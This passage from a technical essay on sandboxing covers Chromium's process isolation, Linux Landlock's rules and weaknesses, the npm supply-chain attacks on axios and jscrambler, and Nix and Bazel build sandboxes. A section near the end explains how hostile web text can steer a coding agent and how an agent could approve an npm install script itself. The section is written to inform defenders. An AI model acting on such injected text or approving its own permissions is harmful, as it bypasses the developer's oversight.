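A list of permitted calls can also allow too much, because one call may offer many features when the program needs only a few. Project Zero's *From Chrome renderer code exec to kernel* (2025) reports that the filter left open a little-used socket feature that Chrome never needed, which gave access to a flaw in the kernel. Chromium has since blocked the feature. Testing shows which calls a program needs but doesn't reveal permissions it never uses, so someone has to review the options of each permitted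 call to find them.

Even so, least privilege is easy to apply to the renderer compared with a shell that runs commands for a coding assistant. The shell may have to start a compiler, a test suite or a tool the developer has just installed, and nobody can list in advance the system calls those programs will make with the same confidence.

### Data already inside the process

The access guarantee limits the effects a program has outside its own memory. This left a gap in Chromium, whose renderers could hold pages from several websites at once. A hostile page could embed the victim's banking site in a frame, and the browser would load both into one renderer, along with the victim's private data from the bank. Browsers forbid scripts from one site to read another site's pages, but the renderer itself enforced part of that rule. An attacker who took over the renderer could read everything in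 its memory without making a forbidden system call.

*Site Isolation* (Reis, Moshchuk and Oskov, 2019) describes how Google closed most of this gap by giving each site its own renderer processes. The paper considers two attackers. One exploits a bug to control the renderer and can send false messages to the browser process. The other cannot run native code but can read the renderer's memory through attacks such as Spectre, which became public in 2018. Processors save time by running instructions before it is known whether they are needed, and a script can detect traces of the data used by instructions that were run unnecessarily. This requires no browser bug, so browser developers cannot simply patch it. They tried making clocks less precise and adding protective instructions to compiled scripts, but Chrome's team judged the second approach impractical, partly because it slowed some workloads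 by up to 15%. Site Isolation instead assumes that a page can read all the memory in its process, and keeps other sites' data out of that process.

Separate processes alone do not keep one site's data out of another site's process, because web pages may load scripts and images from other sites. A hostile page could request a bank's data file as if it were an image. The image would fail to display, but the data would already be in the attacker's process. Chrome therefore withholds a response from another site when it can confirm that the content is a type likely to be sensitive, such as a web page or a structured data file. Many sites mislabel their files, so Chrome also checks the start of the content. Reis and colleagues found that this blocks under 1% of responses, whereas trusting the labels alone would have blocked 20% and broken many sites. Images, media and scripts from other sites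 still enter the process, so they remain exposed.

By default, Chrome also isolates only whole sites, such as everything under example.com, even though the web distinguishes between subdomains. When Reis and colleagues designed the system, up to 13.4% of page loads used a feature that let subdomains of one site merge their access, and isolating each subdomain would have broken those pages.

### What Site Isolation cost and where it runs

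The work took five years and changed or added about 450,000 lines of code. Reis and colleagues measured the effect on users over two weeks in October 2018, comparing equal groups with and without the feature. The median number of renderer processes rose from 4.4 to 6.2, but each process was smaller, and total memory use rose by 9 to 13%. The time until a page first showed content increased by at most 2.25%. Going back or forward to a cached page took up to 28% longer, because there was no network wait to hide the time needed to start a process.

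These figures come from Windows users who had left usage reporting on, so they are only a rough guide to Linux. They also depend on people keeping several tabs open, which lets pages from the same site share a process. When the team loaded single pages in an otherwise empty browser, one page that needed ten processes used 89% more memory.

The evidence for the benefit is good, though it comes from the people who built the system. In Chrome's security reports for 2014 to 2018, Reis and colleagues found 94 bugs that let an attacker read pages across sites. They argue that the design of process separation defeats this class of bug, within the limits above. They received two such reports in the six months after the launch, compared with nine in the six months before. The design argument is stronger evidence than these counts, which are too small to prove much and may have fallen because researchers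 moved on to other targets.

Site Isolation coverage still depends on the device. Chrome turned it on for desktop computers in 2018, where it at first protected against attacks like Spectre. Chromium Blog's *Recent Site Isolation improvements* (2019) announced that it also helped against fully compromised renderers. According to Chromium's *Process Model and Site Isolation*, all desktop systems isolate every site. Android devices with roughly 2 GB of memory or more isolate only selected sites, mainly those where users log in. Google estimated that an early version of this used 3 to 5% more memory, 9to5Google reported. Android devices with less memory have no Site Isolation, and neither does Chrome on iPhones, where it has to use Apple's rendering engine.

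Reis and colleagues leave cross-site scripting out of scope. In this attack, an attacker gets a script into a site's own page, for instance by posting a comment that the site displays without sanitizing it. The browser runs the script as part of that page, in the site's own process and with the logged-in user's access to the site. If the site is a bank, the script can request the user's account data and may be able to order a payment. Neither the filter nor the browser process would block these requests, because they come from the bank's own renderer and concern the bank's own data.

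## Landlock: a program that gives up its own rights

A seccomp filter cannot check file paths, so Chromium also needs an empty root directory and a broker, which is a lot of engineering for the maintainer of a small file converter. Landlock, a security module added in Linux 5.13 in 2021, lets any process restrict its own access by folder and network port. The process can't remove these restrictions afterwards.

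### Sandboxing without an administrator

Linux already had security modules, such as SELinux and AppArmor, that decide access file by file, but administrators write the policies for a whole machine. Morris (2021), in *[GIT PULL][Security] Add new Landlock LSM*, presented Landlock to the kernel's maintainers as sandboxing for unprivileged applications.

Emilua's *Software sandboxing* (2025), a guide from the blog of a Lua runtime, takes its definition of sandboxing from a 2009 talk by Julien Tinnes and Chris Evans. They described it as the ability to restrict a process's privileges from within a program, at the program's own discretion and without administrative authority on the machine. Firefox, for example, runs third-party plugins for copy-protected video, and its developers don't want those plugins to read everything in the user's home folder. Administrators have tools for running a service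 under a separate account, but these don't help a developer who wants to set limits from inside a program.

The kernel can let any process use Landlock because Landlock only takes rights away. Its checks apply in addition to ordinary file permissions and any other security module, and it can't grant access that those deny. As with seccomp filters, an unprivileged process must have no_new_privs set to use it.

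### Three calls and one converter

Suppose a converter turns documents into web pages. It needs the programs, libraries and fonts in /usr. It reads documents from /home/ana/in and writes pages to /home/ana/out, both in the home folder of a user called Ana. It also downloads page templates over TCP port 443, the usual port for encrypted web traffic.

The converter first calls landlock_create_ruleset with a list of the rights Landlock should control, known as handled rights. The kernel will refuse every handled right unless a rule grants it. The call returns a file descriptor for an empty ruleset.

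Next, the converter calls landlock_add_rule for each folder or port. For a folder, it opens the folder and passes the file descriptor to the kernel with the rights to grant. The kernel therefore attaches the rule to the folder itself rather than to its path. When a program later opens a file, Landlock checks access after the kernel has followed the path to an actual file, which avoids the race that rules out path checks in a seccomp filter.

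Finally, the converter calls landlock_restrict_self, which puts the ruleset into force. In words, its policy is:

```
handled    all file rights, TCP and UDP ports, capabilities, namespaces
scoped     signals, abstract UNIX sockets
/usr       read files, list folders, execute
in         read files, list folders
out        create files, write, truncate
TCP 443    connect
```

With the scoped line, the converter can send signals only to processes in its own sandbox or one nested inside it, and can connect only to abstract UNIX sockets (named connection points for programs on one machine) that those processes created. Scoping allows no exceptions to either limit.

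Landlock has separate rights for writing to a file and truncating it (cutting it short, often to nothing), so a program can truncate a file it has no right to write to. Salaün recommends granting both rights or neither, since calls that overwrite an existing file often need both.

The list of handled rights exists for compatibility. When a newer kernel can restrict another right, an older program has not listed it, so the update doesn't change the program's sandbox or break the program. However, Landlock also doesn't restrict any right that a developer forgets to list. If the converter left truncation off its list, it could empty any file that Ana's account can write to. The only exception is the right to move or link files between folders, which every ruleset denies unless a rule grants it.

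### The decision rule

Each enforced ruleset forms a layer. Let H(L) be the set of rights that layer L handles, and let each rule in L be a pair (d, A), where d is a file or folder and A is the set of rights granted there. For a file f and a right r:

A Landlock ruleset lists the access rights it handles, and it denies each of them on a file unless one of its rules grants that right on the file or on a directory above it. The ruleset allows any right it does not handle.

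The access succeeds ⇔ every layer allows r on f, and all the kernel's other checks agree.

Here "on the path" means d is the file itself or a folder above it. The right to move files between folders counts as handled in every layer. A port rule must match the port number exactly.

When the converter opens /home/ana/in/letter.odt for reading, the kernel finds a rule on /home/ana/in that grants reading, so the layer allows it. When the converter tries to open a login key in /home/ana/.ssh, the kernel finds no rule on the file or any directory above it, so the call fails.

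Now suppose the converter starts an image tool from /usr/bin, and the tool imposes its own ruleset, which grants reading in /usr and in all of /home/ana. The tool now has two layers, the converter's and its own. It can read the letter because both layers allow that, but it can't read the login key because the converter's layer still denies access, and no ruleset the tool adds can change that.

Within a layer, rules only add rights. A rule can't grant access to Ana's home folder and exclude .ssh, so a developer who wants this has to list the other folders one by one. In any case, Salaün advises putting rights on folders as far down the tree as possible. In his example, a read-only documents folder beside a read-write temporary folder is better than a read-only home folder with a read-write folder inside it. Each folder's rights then stay the same if somebody moves it.

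### Children, threads and the limit of 16

Every process that the converter starts inherits its Landlock layers. Landlock is therefore useful even for programs that were not written to use it, because a small launcher can restrict itself and then start the program.

A sandboxed process also can't debug a process outside its sandbox. If it could, it might take control of an unrestricted process and use that process's rights.

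By default, landlock_restrict_self restricts only the calling thread and any threads or processes it starts later. The process's other existing threads keep their rights. Because threads of one process share memory, an attacker who controls a restricted thread can probably make an unrestricted one perform the forbidden operations. The converter should therefore restrict itself before it starts any threads. Since version 8 of Landlock's interface, it can instead restrict all of its threads at once.

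A thread can have at most 16 layers. Further calls to landlock_restrict_self fail and leave the existing layers in force. One program is unlikely to need 16, but a container manager may start a shell that starts a build tool that starts the converter, and each may add a layer. Salaün suggests that a program that launches others should build its ruleset carefully and enforce it once.

### Why moving a file may not widen rights

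Because rights depend on where a file is, moving a file can change them. Suppose the converter could move Ana's letter from the `in` folder, where it has no right to write, to the `out` folder, where it does. It could then alter a document that the policy was meant to protect.

The first version of Landlock avoided the problem by refusing all moves and links between folders. Since version 2, the kernel allows a move under these conditions:

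- The layer grants the right to move files on both the source and the destination folder.
- The file gains no right at the destination that it lacked at the source.
- The process may remove that type of file from the source and create it at the destination.

Linking a file doesn't require the right to remove it, because the original stays in place. The converter's policy allows no moves. Even if it did, a move between `in` and `out` would fail in either direction, because the file would become writable in `out` or readable in `in`. A move that would widen rights fails with the same error as a move between two disks, and many programs respond by copying the file instead. The converter can copy the letter to `out`, because it may read the original and create the copy, but it cannot delete the original.

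The kernel also stops a process with file restrictions from mounting file systems, because mounting is another way to change where a file appears. As a side effect, tools that build a container by mounting folders don't work inside such a sandbox.

### What the converter can and cannot do

On a kernel that supports the whole policy, the outcomes are:

| Outcome | Attempt |
|---|---|
| Allowed | Read a document in the folder in |
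| Allowed | Start a program from /usr, which inherits the limits |
| Allowed | Create or overwrite a page in the folder out |
| Allowed | Connect to any computer on TCP port 443 |
| Refused | Read Ana's login keys or email |
| Refused | Change, empty or delete a document in the folder in |
| Refused | Start a program file that it saved in the folder out |
| Refused | Connect to another TCP port, or send UDP messages |
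| Refused | Send a signal to Ana's other programs |
| Refused | Create a namespace or use a Linux capability |
| Not seen by Landlock | Check whether a file exists, and read its size and dates |
| Not seen by Landlock | Change the permission bits of Ana's files |
| Not seen by Landlock | Read and write files that were already open |
| Not seen by Landlock | Choose what to send over a permitted connection |

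The kernel won't run a file in out as a program, but the converter can still run new code. /usr usually contains interpreters for languages such as Python, and the converter can start one and pass it code as data. That code runs under the converter's policy, so the access guarantee still holds.

The policy is also a little too strict to work in practice. To connect to a server by name, the converter has to look up the address, which usually means sending a UDP message to port 53. Salaün's example allows port 53 for both TCP and UDP, along with a temporary local UDP port for the reply. Many programs also read the name server's address from a file in /etc, which the converter can't open. The converter could look up the address before it enforces the policy, or the policy could include a few more rules.

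### Ports without hosts

Landlock's network rules apply to ports, not to particular computers. Nearly every web server uses port 443, so a converter allowed to connect to one template server on that port can also connect to a stranger's server.

This matters if a hostile document takes over the converter through a bug, or steers it the way a PostScript file could steer ghostscript. The document can't make the converter read Ana's login keys, but it can make the converter send every document in the folder `in` to the stranger's server, which is permitted misuse.

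The converter can do better by giving up rights in stages. It downloads its templates, closes the connection, adds a second layer that handles TCP and grants no port, and only then opens the first document. By the time it reads any hostile text, it can no longer make a TCP connection. It has to close the old connection because Landlock checks when a program connects, not what it sends afterwards.

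This staging works because the converter needs the network only at the start. A coding assistant keeps switching between reading files and fetching pages, and it can't give up network access for one step and regain it for the next, because a process can't undo its Landlock restrictions. The assistant's developers would have to run different steps in different processes.

The converter imposes the policy on itself, so its code is part of the trusted computing base until landlock_restrict_self returns. If a program may be hostile from its first instruction, a launcher has to impose the policy before starting it.

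### Open files and uncovered calls

The kernel checks the right to read or write a file when a program opens it, not on each later read or write. A file that the converter opened before enforcing its policy therefore stays usable, even if the policy forbids opening it. This is useful for a log or settings file that the converter needs but shouldn't be able to reopen. It is dangerous when a launcher accidentally leaves files open, because the program it starts inherits them.

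A program started from a terminal normally inherits it as an open file, and on older systems it could use the terminal to control other programs attached to it. Modern kernels normally require administrator rights for this, though the requirement is configurable for one of the two commands involved. On older kernels, Salaün recommends closing inherited terminals or reopening them without the right to send device commands.

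Some Landlock rights stay with the open file. If a sandboxed process opens a file that it may not truncate and passes the file descriptor to an unrestricted process, the recipient can't truncate the file through that descriptor either.

Landlock cannot restrict several groups of file-related calls. Salaün lists chdir, stat, flock, chmod, chown, setxattr, utime, fcntl and access. With stat, the converter can learn the size and dates of a login key if it can guess the file's name. Chmod is more serious because the converter could use it to make one of Ana's private files readable to other accounts on the machine, even though it couldn't read the file itself.

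The policy P that Landlock enforces therefore allows more than the rules grant. It includes every action that falls under a right the program didn't handle and every action that Landlock has no right for, so anyone who reads only the rules will underestimate what P allows.

A seccomp filter can close part of the gap by blocking every chmod call, since a converter can probably do without chmod. Stat is harder to give up because ordinary programs use it constantly.

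### Twelve versions

Landlock's developers started with files and have added other resources since. Each addition to the interface raises its version number:

| Version | Linux release | What it made restrictable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.13 (2021) | Reading, writing and executing files; listing folders; creating and removing entries |
| 2 | 5.19 (2022) | Moving and linking files between folders, which version 1 always refused |
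| 3 | 6.2 (2023) | Truncating files |
| 4 | 6.7 (2024) | Claiming a local TCP port; connecting to a remote one |
| 5 | 6.10 (2024) | Most device-specific commands sent through ioctl |
| 6 | 6.12 (2024) | Signals and abstract UNIX sockets that reach outside the sandbox |
| 7 | 6.15 (2025) | Nothing new; added logs of refused requests |
| 8 | 7.0 (2026) | Nothing new; added enforcement on all threads at once |
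| 9 | 7.1 (2026) | Connecting to UNIX sockets that have a path in the file system |
| 10 | 7.2 (2026) | Claiming a local UDP port; sending to a remote one |
| 11 | 7.3 (2026) | Nothing new; added a way to set no_new_privs only if enforcement succeeds |
| 12 | 7.4 (in testing) | Linux capabilities; creating and joining namespaces |

Landlock took four years to reach version 7, but each kernel release in 2026 has brought a new version. Salaün (2026), in *[GIT PULL] Landlock update for v7.0-rc1*, submitted the first of these in February, which added thread-wide enforcement.

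Version 9 matters because many services on a Linux machine, some with far more rights than the user, accept requests through a UNIX socket with a path. Before version 9 added control over these sockets (Salaün (2026), in *[GIT PULL] Landlock update for v7.1-rc1*), a sandboxed program could contact any such service that the user's account could reach.

By default, the kernel in version 7 logs refused requests from a program that restricted itself, since such a program should know its own limits and a violation suggests a bug or an attack. If a launcher imposes the policy and then starts another program, the kernel does not log that program's refused requests unless the launcher asks it to. Someone running untrusted commands through a launcher may want to turn this logging on, although Salaün warns of noisy logs when programs don't expect to be restricted. The logs contain only refused requests,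 so they omit an upload over port 443 that Landlock allowed.

Version 12 deals with user namespaces. A process that creates one holds every Linux capability inside it, and no_new_privs doesn't prevent this. These capabilities don't let the process break its file rules, but they expose kernel code that ordinary programs can't reach. *[PATCH v3 00/12] Landlock*, the July 2026 patch series for this feature, uses two permissions, one for acquiring namespaces and one for using capabilities. Salaün recommends handling both, since restricting only one leaves a way to reach more of the kernel. For example, to create a private network namespace, a process would need one rule for that type of namespace and another for the relevant capability.

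These two permissions also differ from file rights in how they cover future additions. A program that handles capabilities denies every capability it does not list, including any that later kernels add.

The kernel release is only a rough guide to the Landlock version. *Landlock news #5* (Salaün, 2025) reports that Red Hat Enterprise Linux 9.6 offers version 5 on a kernel numbered 5.14, because Red Hat backported the newer features. Landlock may also be missing from the kernel build or disabled at boot. A program should therefore get the version from the kernel, using a special form of landlock_create_ruleset.

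Version 12 will take a while to become common. Salaün (2026), in *[GIT PULL] Landlock update for v7.3-rc1*, did not include it among the changes submitted in August, but it is in the kernel's documentation for October, which suggests that it will arrive in Linux 7.4. TecAdmin (2026), in *Linux 7.4 Preview*, expects the stable release around 20 December. Larabel (2026), in *Linux 7.4-rc1 Released With Nice Performance Improvements, AMD Ryzen Zen 6 Preparations*, thought 7.4 would probably become the year's long-term kernel, the one that servers tend to stay on. A day later Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable kernels, said he was planning on 7.3. If he keeps to that, many servers will stay on version 11 until the next long-term kernel, unless their distributor adds the feature to the older one.

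### Errata and missed checks

Landlock's developers number the corrections that programs might need to know about. They have published four:

| Erratum | Type of fault |
|---|---|
| 1 | Too strict: TCP rules also blocked other network protocols |
| 2 | Too strict: signal limits applied between threads of the same process |
| 3 | Too weak: in unusual mount arrangements, moving or linking a file could widen the rights to it |
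| 4 | Wrong right: creating a marker for a deleted file needed the right to create a device |

The first erratum also makes clear that TCP rules apply only to TCP, so a program may be able to use another protocol if the kernel offers one. A seccomp filter can stop the program from creating such connections.

In the summer of 2026, the developers fixed two faults that are more worrying than most of the numbered ones, because both weakened the sandbox. In June, Salaün (2026), in *[GIT PULL] Landlock update for v7.2-rc1*, submitted a fix for signal scoping, which had not covered one indirect way of sending a signal. In July, Salaün (2026), in *[GIT PULL] Landlock fix for v7.2-rc4*, submitted a fix for a way of opening a TCP connection that skipped the port check. In both cases the kernel failed to apply a correct policy on one route, which is a failure of complete mediation.

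Landlock's own code is small for a part of the kernel. According to the July request, the module has 2,357 lines, and tests run 91.8% of them. That coverage is good, but it is little evidence that no checks are missing, because it measures only code that has been written. To avoid missing a check, the developers have to know every route by which the rest of a very large kernel can send a signal or open a connection, and other people keep adding routes.

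A program can ask the kernel which numbered errata it has fixed. Salaün says almost no program should, because a developer might respond to an unfixed fault by switching the sandbox off, which would be worse. The two fixes from 2026 have no number in the October documentation, so a program couldn't detect them this way. The version number doesn't show them either. A kernel that reports version 4 supports TCP rules, but only its update history shows whether it includes the July fix.

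### Enforcing whatever the kernel supports

A developer who distributes the converter doesn't know which kernels it will run on, so Salaün strongly encourages a best-effort approach. The program checks which Landlock version the kernel supports, removes the rights that version doesn't support from its handled list and from each rule, and enforces the rest. His example program prints a message and continues without a sandbox if Landlock is missing, but prints nothing if only some rights are missing.

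On an older kernel, the converter's sandbox can be much weaker than its source code suggests. Landlock versions 1 and 2 can't block truncation, so a hostile document could make the converter empty any file that Ana can write, including the originals in the read-only folder `in`. Under version 3, the converter can still use every TCP port. From version 4 to version 9, the port rule works, but the converter can still send Ana's documents anywhere by UDP. The converter behaves normally in all these cases, so Ana has no reason to suspect that the sandbox is weaker.

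The main argument for best effort is that the realistic alternative is often no sandbox at all. A developer who requires version 10 excludes everyone whose kernel predates the second half of 2026, and users who can't start a program look for an option to turn the check off. Even version 1 keeps an exploited converter from accessing Ana's login keys, which are most of what an attacker would want. Careless strictness can also cause compatibility problems. GNOME's developers ran into some when they used Landlock to sandbox tracker-extract, the program that indexes users' files for search. According to *Landlock news #5*, a library with best-effort support would have avoided them.

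Best effort can also cause failures on newer kernels. Suppose the converter's code handles UDP wherever the kernel supports it, but its developer tests it only under version 9. Name lookups work in the test because version 9 can't restrict UDP, then fail when a user upgrades to version 10. The promise that an update won't make a sandbox stricter covers a program only if its developer has tested all the rights it handles, so developers should test on the newest version their code names.

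Whether best effort is good enough depends on whether the user would run the program without a sandbox. Ana would run the converter anyway. She trusts its authors and uses the sandbox in case they made a mistake, so any restriction is a gain. Somebody who runs a stranger's build script, or commands from a steerable program, may be willing to do so only inside a sandbox. For that person, a sandbox that silently drops a rule is worse than an error message, because it can lead them to run a program they would otherwise have refused to run.

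A launcher can set a minimum Landlock version for the rights that matter, refuse to start the program if the kernel doesn't meet it, and use best effort for the rest. Salaün's objection to switching the sandbox off doesn't apply to that refusal. A policy meant to protect files from damage needs at least version 3. For a policy meant to keep data on the machine, even version 10 isn't enough if port 443 is left open. On an older kernel, the launcher can put the program in an empty network namespace instead. Because the launcher already has the version number, it can also report to the user which limits it could not enforce.

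## Build steps: package installation and sealed builds

A typical program depends on many packages, which are bundles of code that other people publish in an online registry. Building the program takes several steps, many of which run code from the packages. A stranger's build script may be malicious from its first instruction, and developers run such scripts every day, often without a sandbox.

### Where other people's code runs

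A package manager such as npm, the usual one for JavaScript, downloads the packages a project needs and the packages those depend on. Until July 2026, npm then ran any install script that a package's author had included. These scripts have legitimate uses, such as compiling part of a package for the user's machine. GitHub, which maintains npm, explains in *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) that npm also started a compilation whenever it found a certain build file in a package, so a package could run code without an install script.

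Later steps run more of this code. A build file can contain any command, and a test suite loads the packages to test the project. All of this runs with the developer's ambient authority, which includes access to login keys and email.

### The axios attack of March 2026

Axios is a JavaScript library for making web requests. Its two release lines normally have over 100 million and 83 million downloads a week, according to Larsen, Lenz and colleagues (2026) in *North Korea-Nexus Threat Actor Compromises Widely Used Axios NPM Package*. They attribute the compromise of the package to a financially motivated group with links to North Korea.

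*Re: Axios Supply-Chain Attack* (Solar Designer, 2026) quotes an account of the attack by Jason Saayman, axios's lead maintainer. The attackers began by posing as the founder of a real company and inviting Saayman to a convincing Slack workspace, then to a video meeting. During the meeting, a message said that something on Saayman's computer was out of date. Saayman installed the missing item, which gave the attackers control of the computer and access to the npm account.

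At 00:21 UTC on 31 March, attackers published a version of axios with one extra dependency, and about 40 minutes later they did the same for the older release line. When a developer installed either version, npm ran the extra package's install script, which fetched a remote-control program from the attackers' server and then removed the evidence of what it had done. Help Net Security's *Axios npm packages backdoored in supply chain attack* (2026) reported that the whole process took about 15 seconds. Both versions were gone from npm by 03:15. In those three hours, the security firm Wiz saw the malicious code run in 3% of the environments it counted as affected.

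The script could access anything the installing account could. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, told organizations to replace cloud keys, login keys, npm tokens and the secrets on their build servers in its alert *Supply Chain Compromise Impacts Axios Node Package Manager* (2026). Stolen npm tokens are especially useful to attackers, who can use them to publish more malicious packages. A worm that spread this way in November 2025 got into 796 packages, according to Datadog Security Labs' *The Shai-Hulud 2.0 npm worm* (2025).

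One of the build systems that ran the malicious axios belonged to OpenAI. OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) reports that the affected job had access to the certificate that identifies the company's Mac applications as genuine. A thief could have used it to make malware look like ChatGPT. OpenAI concluded that the attackers probably did not get the certificate, partly because of when the job loaded it, but revoked it anyway. The job referred to a piece of outside software by a label whose contents can change, rather than by the hash of a fixed version, and set no minimum age for new packages.

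### Asking before a script runs

Version 12 of npm, released in July 2026, no longer runs install scripts from dependencies unless the project allows them. According to GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026), a developer reviews the packages that have scripts and saves an allowlist of the approved ones in the project. npm skips any script that isn't on the list and names its package at the end of the installation.

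This would have stopped the axios script on any machine where nobody had approved it. It would also have stopped an attack on 11 July, within days of the release, when somebody published a malicious version of the build tool jscrambler. Its install script started a program for stealing passwords and keys. The Hacker News' *Compromised jscrambler 8.14.0 npm Release Drops Rust Infostealer During Install* (2026) reported that the program also looked for AI coding tools' settings files, which often contain access keys.

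However, the allowlist only decides whether a script runs. An approved script still has all the developer's rights, and so does the rest of the package's code when the developer later runs the tests. Infosecurity Magazine's *GitHub to Update npm to Thwart Software Supply Chain Attacks* reported that the security researcher Paul McCarty expects many developers to approve scripts without looking, because they care most about getting the build to finish.

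A sandbox around the whole installation would limit the damage, but it must allow some network access because npm has to reach the registry. A Landlock port rule would have blocked the axios script, which used port 8000, but it wouldn't block a script that used port 443, which npm needs. Network access is hard to restrict here because the same process tree downloads packages, which requires the network, and runs strangers' code, which usually doesn't.

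### What a Nix build can see

Nix, a package manager used mainly on Linux, separates the two. Each build step has a recipe, called a derivation, that names the program to run and every input it may use. These restrictions make a strong sandbox, but the *Building* chapter of the Nix manual gives determinism as the main reason for them. If a step can read only its declared inputs, a build that worked once should keep working, and Nix can safely reuse old results.

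An ordinary step has access to very little:

- **Files:** the declared inputs, anything those inputs refer to, and a new temporary directory. On Linux, the step also gets basic devices and information about processes.
- **Settings:** only the environment variables that Nix sets. The one for the home directory contains /homeless-shelter, a path that normally doesn't exist.
- **Network:** a loopback connection, through which the step can talk only to itself.

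The manual specifies what the step can observe, but not how to enforce those limits. On Linux, Nix normally uses namespaces. MyNixOS's *nix.settings.sandbox* lists the sandbox as on by default in NixOS, a Linux distribution built around Nix, and also lists a "relaxed" setting that lets a recipe opt out. That setting is unsuitable for a stranger's recipe, because the stranger could turn the sandbox off.

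### A download with a known result

Builds need to fetch source code, so Nix makes an exception and allows network access for a fixed-output derivation, a recipe that states the cryptographic hash of its result in advance. A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint of a file, and no practical way is known to make two different files with the same fingerprint under a modern hash function.

Suppose a project needs version 2.1 of an image library. The person writing the recipe downloads the archive once, computes its hash h, and records h along with the web address. When somebody else builds the project, Nix starts a download program with the usual limits on files. It adds what the program needs to look up server names and verify certificates. The program fetches the archive, writes it to the output path and exits. Nix then computes the hash of the result. If o is the output and H is the hash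 function, the rule is:

Nix accepts o only if H(o) = h.

If an attacker takes over the library's server and adds a back door to the archive, the hash no longer matches, so Nix rejects the file and the build fails. The same thing happens if the download program is hostile and writes a different file. Nix uses the step's output only if it matches the hash that the recipe's author recorded. Like the access guarantee, this holds for any code c, whatever the server sends.

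A sandbox can restrict the download program to one output directory, but the program could still put anything there, and the next step would use it. Nix limits what the program can reach and also checks its output against a fixed hash. An attacker can still make the download fail, but can't choose what the compiler receives.

Nix processes the output after the program has exited, so the program can't swap the file between the check and its use. But if the program has passed the open file to another process that is still running, that process could change the contents after the check.

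The hash covers only the output, not what the step does with its network access. The step can send its declared inputs to anyone, although for a public library these are usually public. *What is sandboxing, and what does it entail?*, a discussion on the NixOS forum, notes that the step also shares the computer's ordinary network connection instead of getting a private one. It may therefore be able to contact services on the developer's machine or office network, and a matching hash does not undo anything it did there.

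### The compile step

Once the archive is in Nix's store, which holds all inputs and results, the compile step can start. Its recipe lists the archive, a compiler, a shell and a few libraries. Nix sets up a file system containing these, clears the environment variables, and starts the build script in the temporary directory. The script unpacks the archive, compiles the code, perhaps runs its tests, and writes the finished library to the output path. If the script exits successfully, Nix standardizes the file permissions and dates, records which inputs the library refers to, and adds the library to the store.

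Install scripts like those in axios and jscrambler would achieve little here, even if nobody recognized them as malicious. The axios script could not fetch its second program, because the step has no outside network. The jscrambler script carried its programs inside the package, so they could start, but they would find no keys or browser passwords and could not send any out.

### Bazel's weaker seal

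Bazel, a build tool from Google, also requires each step to declare its inputs, but its default sandbox protects much less. Bazel prepares a working directory that contains only the declared inputs, so a compiler that looks for files in the usual way won't find any others. But according to Bazel's manual, the sandbox does not hide the rest of the machine, so a process that knows a file's full path can read it. The sandbox is enough to catch a forgotten dependency, which is what the designers cared about, because an undeclared input can leave a wrong result in a cache that a whole team shares. It doesn't stop a malicious process from stealing login keys, which are usually in a well-known place.

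Bazel's stronger Linux sandbox makes everything outside the working directory read-only. In the manual's example, this stops a faulty test from deleting the user's home directory. When a build step ends, the sandbox also ends every process the step started, so a remote-control program left running in the background would stop too.

Bazel allows build steps to access the network by default. Its developers once blocked access, but a Linux kernel bug made blocking slow, and the change recorded in Bazel's *sandbox* allowed access again for any step not marked otherwise. Projects can now block it by default with one setting, which Aspect's *bazelrc flags you should enable* recommends so that builds don't come to depend on remote services.

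| | Nix download | Nix compile step | Bazel step, Linux sandbox with default network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files it can read | Declared inputs and a few system files | Declared inputs and a few system files | Anything the user can read |
| Outside network | Yes | No | Yes |
| Result fixed in advance | Yes, by hash | No | No |

With these defaults, the sandbox permits a malicious Bazel step to read the developer's login keys and send them to an attacker. Turning off network access blocks the easiest way to leak the keys, but the step could still copy one into its output.

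Bazel may also use a weaker sandbox than the project's developers expect. Its Linux sandbox usually can't run inside an ordinary Docker container, and Bazel then falls back to one that only arranges the working directory. As with best-effort Landlock, this happens without warning. If a project requires the Linux sandbox by name, Bazel stops with an error when that sandbox is unavailable.

### When nobody knows the right output

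Even Nix's compile step has no hash to check its result against, because nobody knows a new program's hash before it has been built. Nix normally names the output by a hash of the build's inputs, which can't show whether the output is good.

A sealed build protects the machine that does the building much better than it protects the people who use the product. A hostile compiler could add a back door to every program it compiles without violating the access guarantee, because it would still read only declared inputs, use no network and write only to its output path. The harm would come later, when somebody runs the finished program outside the sandbox with their own account's rights. The same can happen with other files that host tools pick up from a sandbox.

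Deterministic builds help with part of this problem. If two organizations build the same recipe on separate machines and get different results, someone may have tampered with the build on one of the machines. But if both use the same compiler and it inserts a back door, the results will still match.

A poisoned dependency can also pass every check. A developer who updated axios at 02:00 on 31 March and then recorded its hash would have recorded the malicious version's hash, and every later download would have matched it. A hash recorded the week before would have kept the old version, so the protection depends on how carefully somebody chose the version before recording its hash.

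Waiting before installing a new release is an easy way to choose more carefully. CISA recommends installing only packages that are at least seven days old, and even a one-day wait would have avoided the malicious axios releases. The delay works only if somebody examines new releases in the meantime. Security firms now do this automatically, and one flagged the malicious jscrambler release within six minutes. A blanket delay also holds back urgent security fixes, so GitHub's update tool, Dependabot, waits three days for routine updates but proposes security updates immediately.

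### A language model doing the same work

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a failing test in the same project. The agent reads the error message, opens two source files, searches the web for the message, and finds a discussion that recommends another library. It installs the library, edits the code and runs the test again. Nobody could have listed these steps in advance, because each one depended on what the agent read in the step before.

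The developer could declare the project's files as inputs, but not the web pages or the new library, because nobody knew the agent would need them. A list of permitted websites would be either broad or often wrong. The developer also can't declare the output's hash in advance, because computing it requires already having the correct fix.

Hostile text can also do more in this setting. In a Nix build, a poisoned source file can corrupt the result of its own step and of any step that uses that result, but it cannot add a download or give a later step another input, because the recipes are already fixed. By contrast, a model that reads a hostile sentence in the web discussion may choose different files, a different website and a different package for the rest of the task.

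npm's new allowlist has the same weakness when an agent does the installing, which Rojas (2026), in *A 16-year-old default flipped off on July 8*, reports is now common. The list is in the project's own settings file. An agent with permission to edit that file can approve an install script itself, so the approval may come from the program that a stranger has just steered.

Some of the agent's work can still go through a sealed build. The agent can propose a new dependency, and a person can check the version and record its hash before Nix downloads it and runs the tests without a network. The agent's own edits are still an output that nobody could specify beforehand, but they are source code rather than a compiled program, so the developer can read them before running them.

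## Two coding agents that run their commands in a sandbox: Claude Code and Codex

Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are coding agents that can edit and test software on a developer's own machine. Unlike the steps of a Nix build, which a recipe lists, theirs can't be listed in advance. So on Linux, both can run the model's shell commands in a sandbox with broad limits and ask the user about most actions beyond those limits.

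### Approval fatigue

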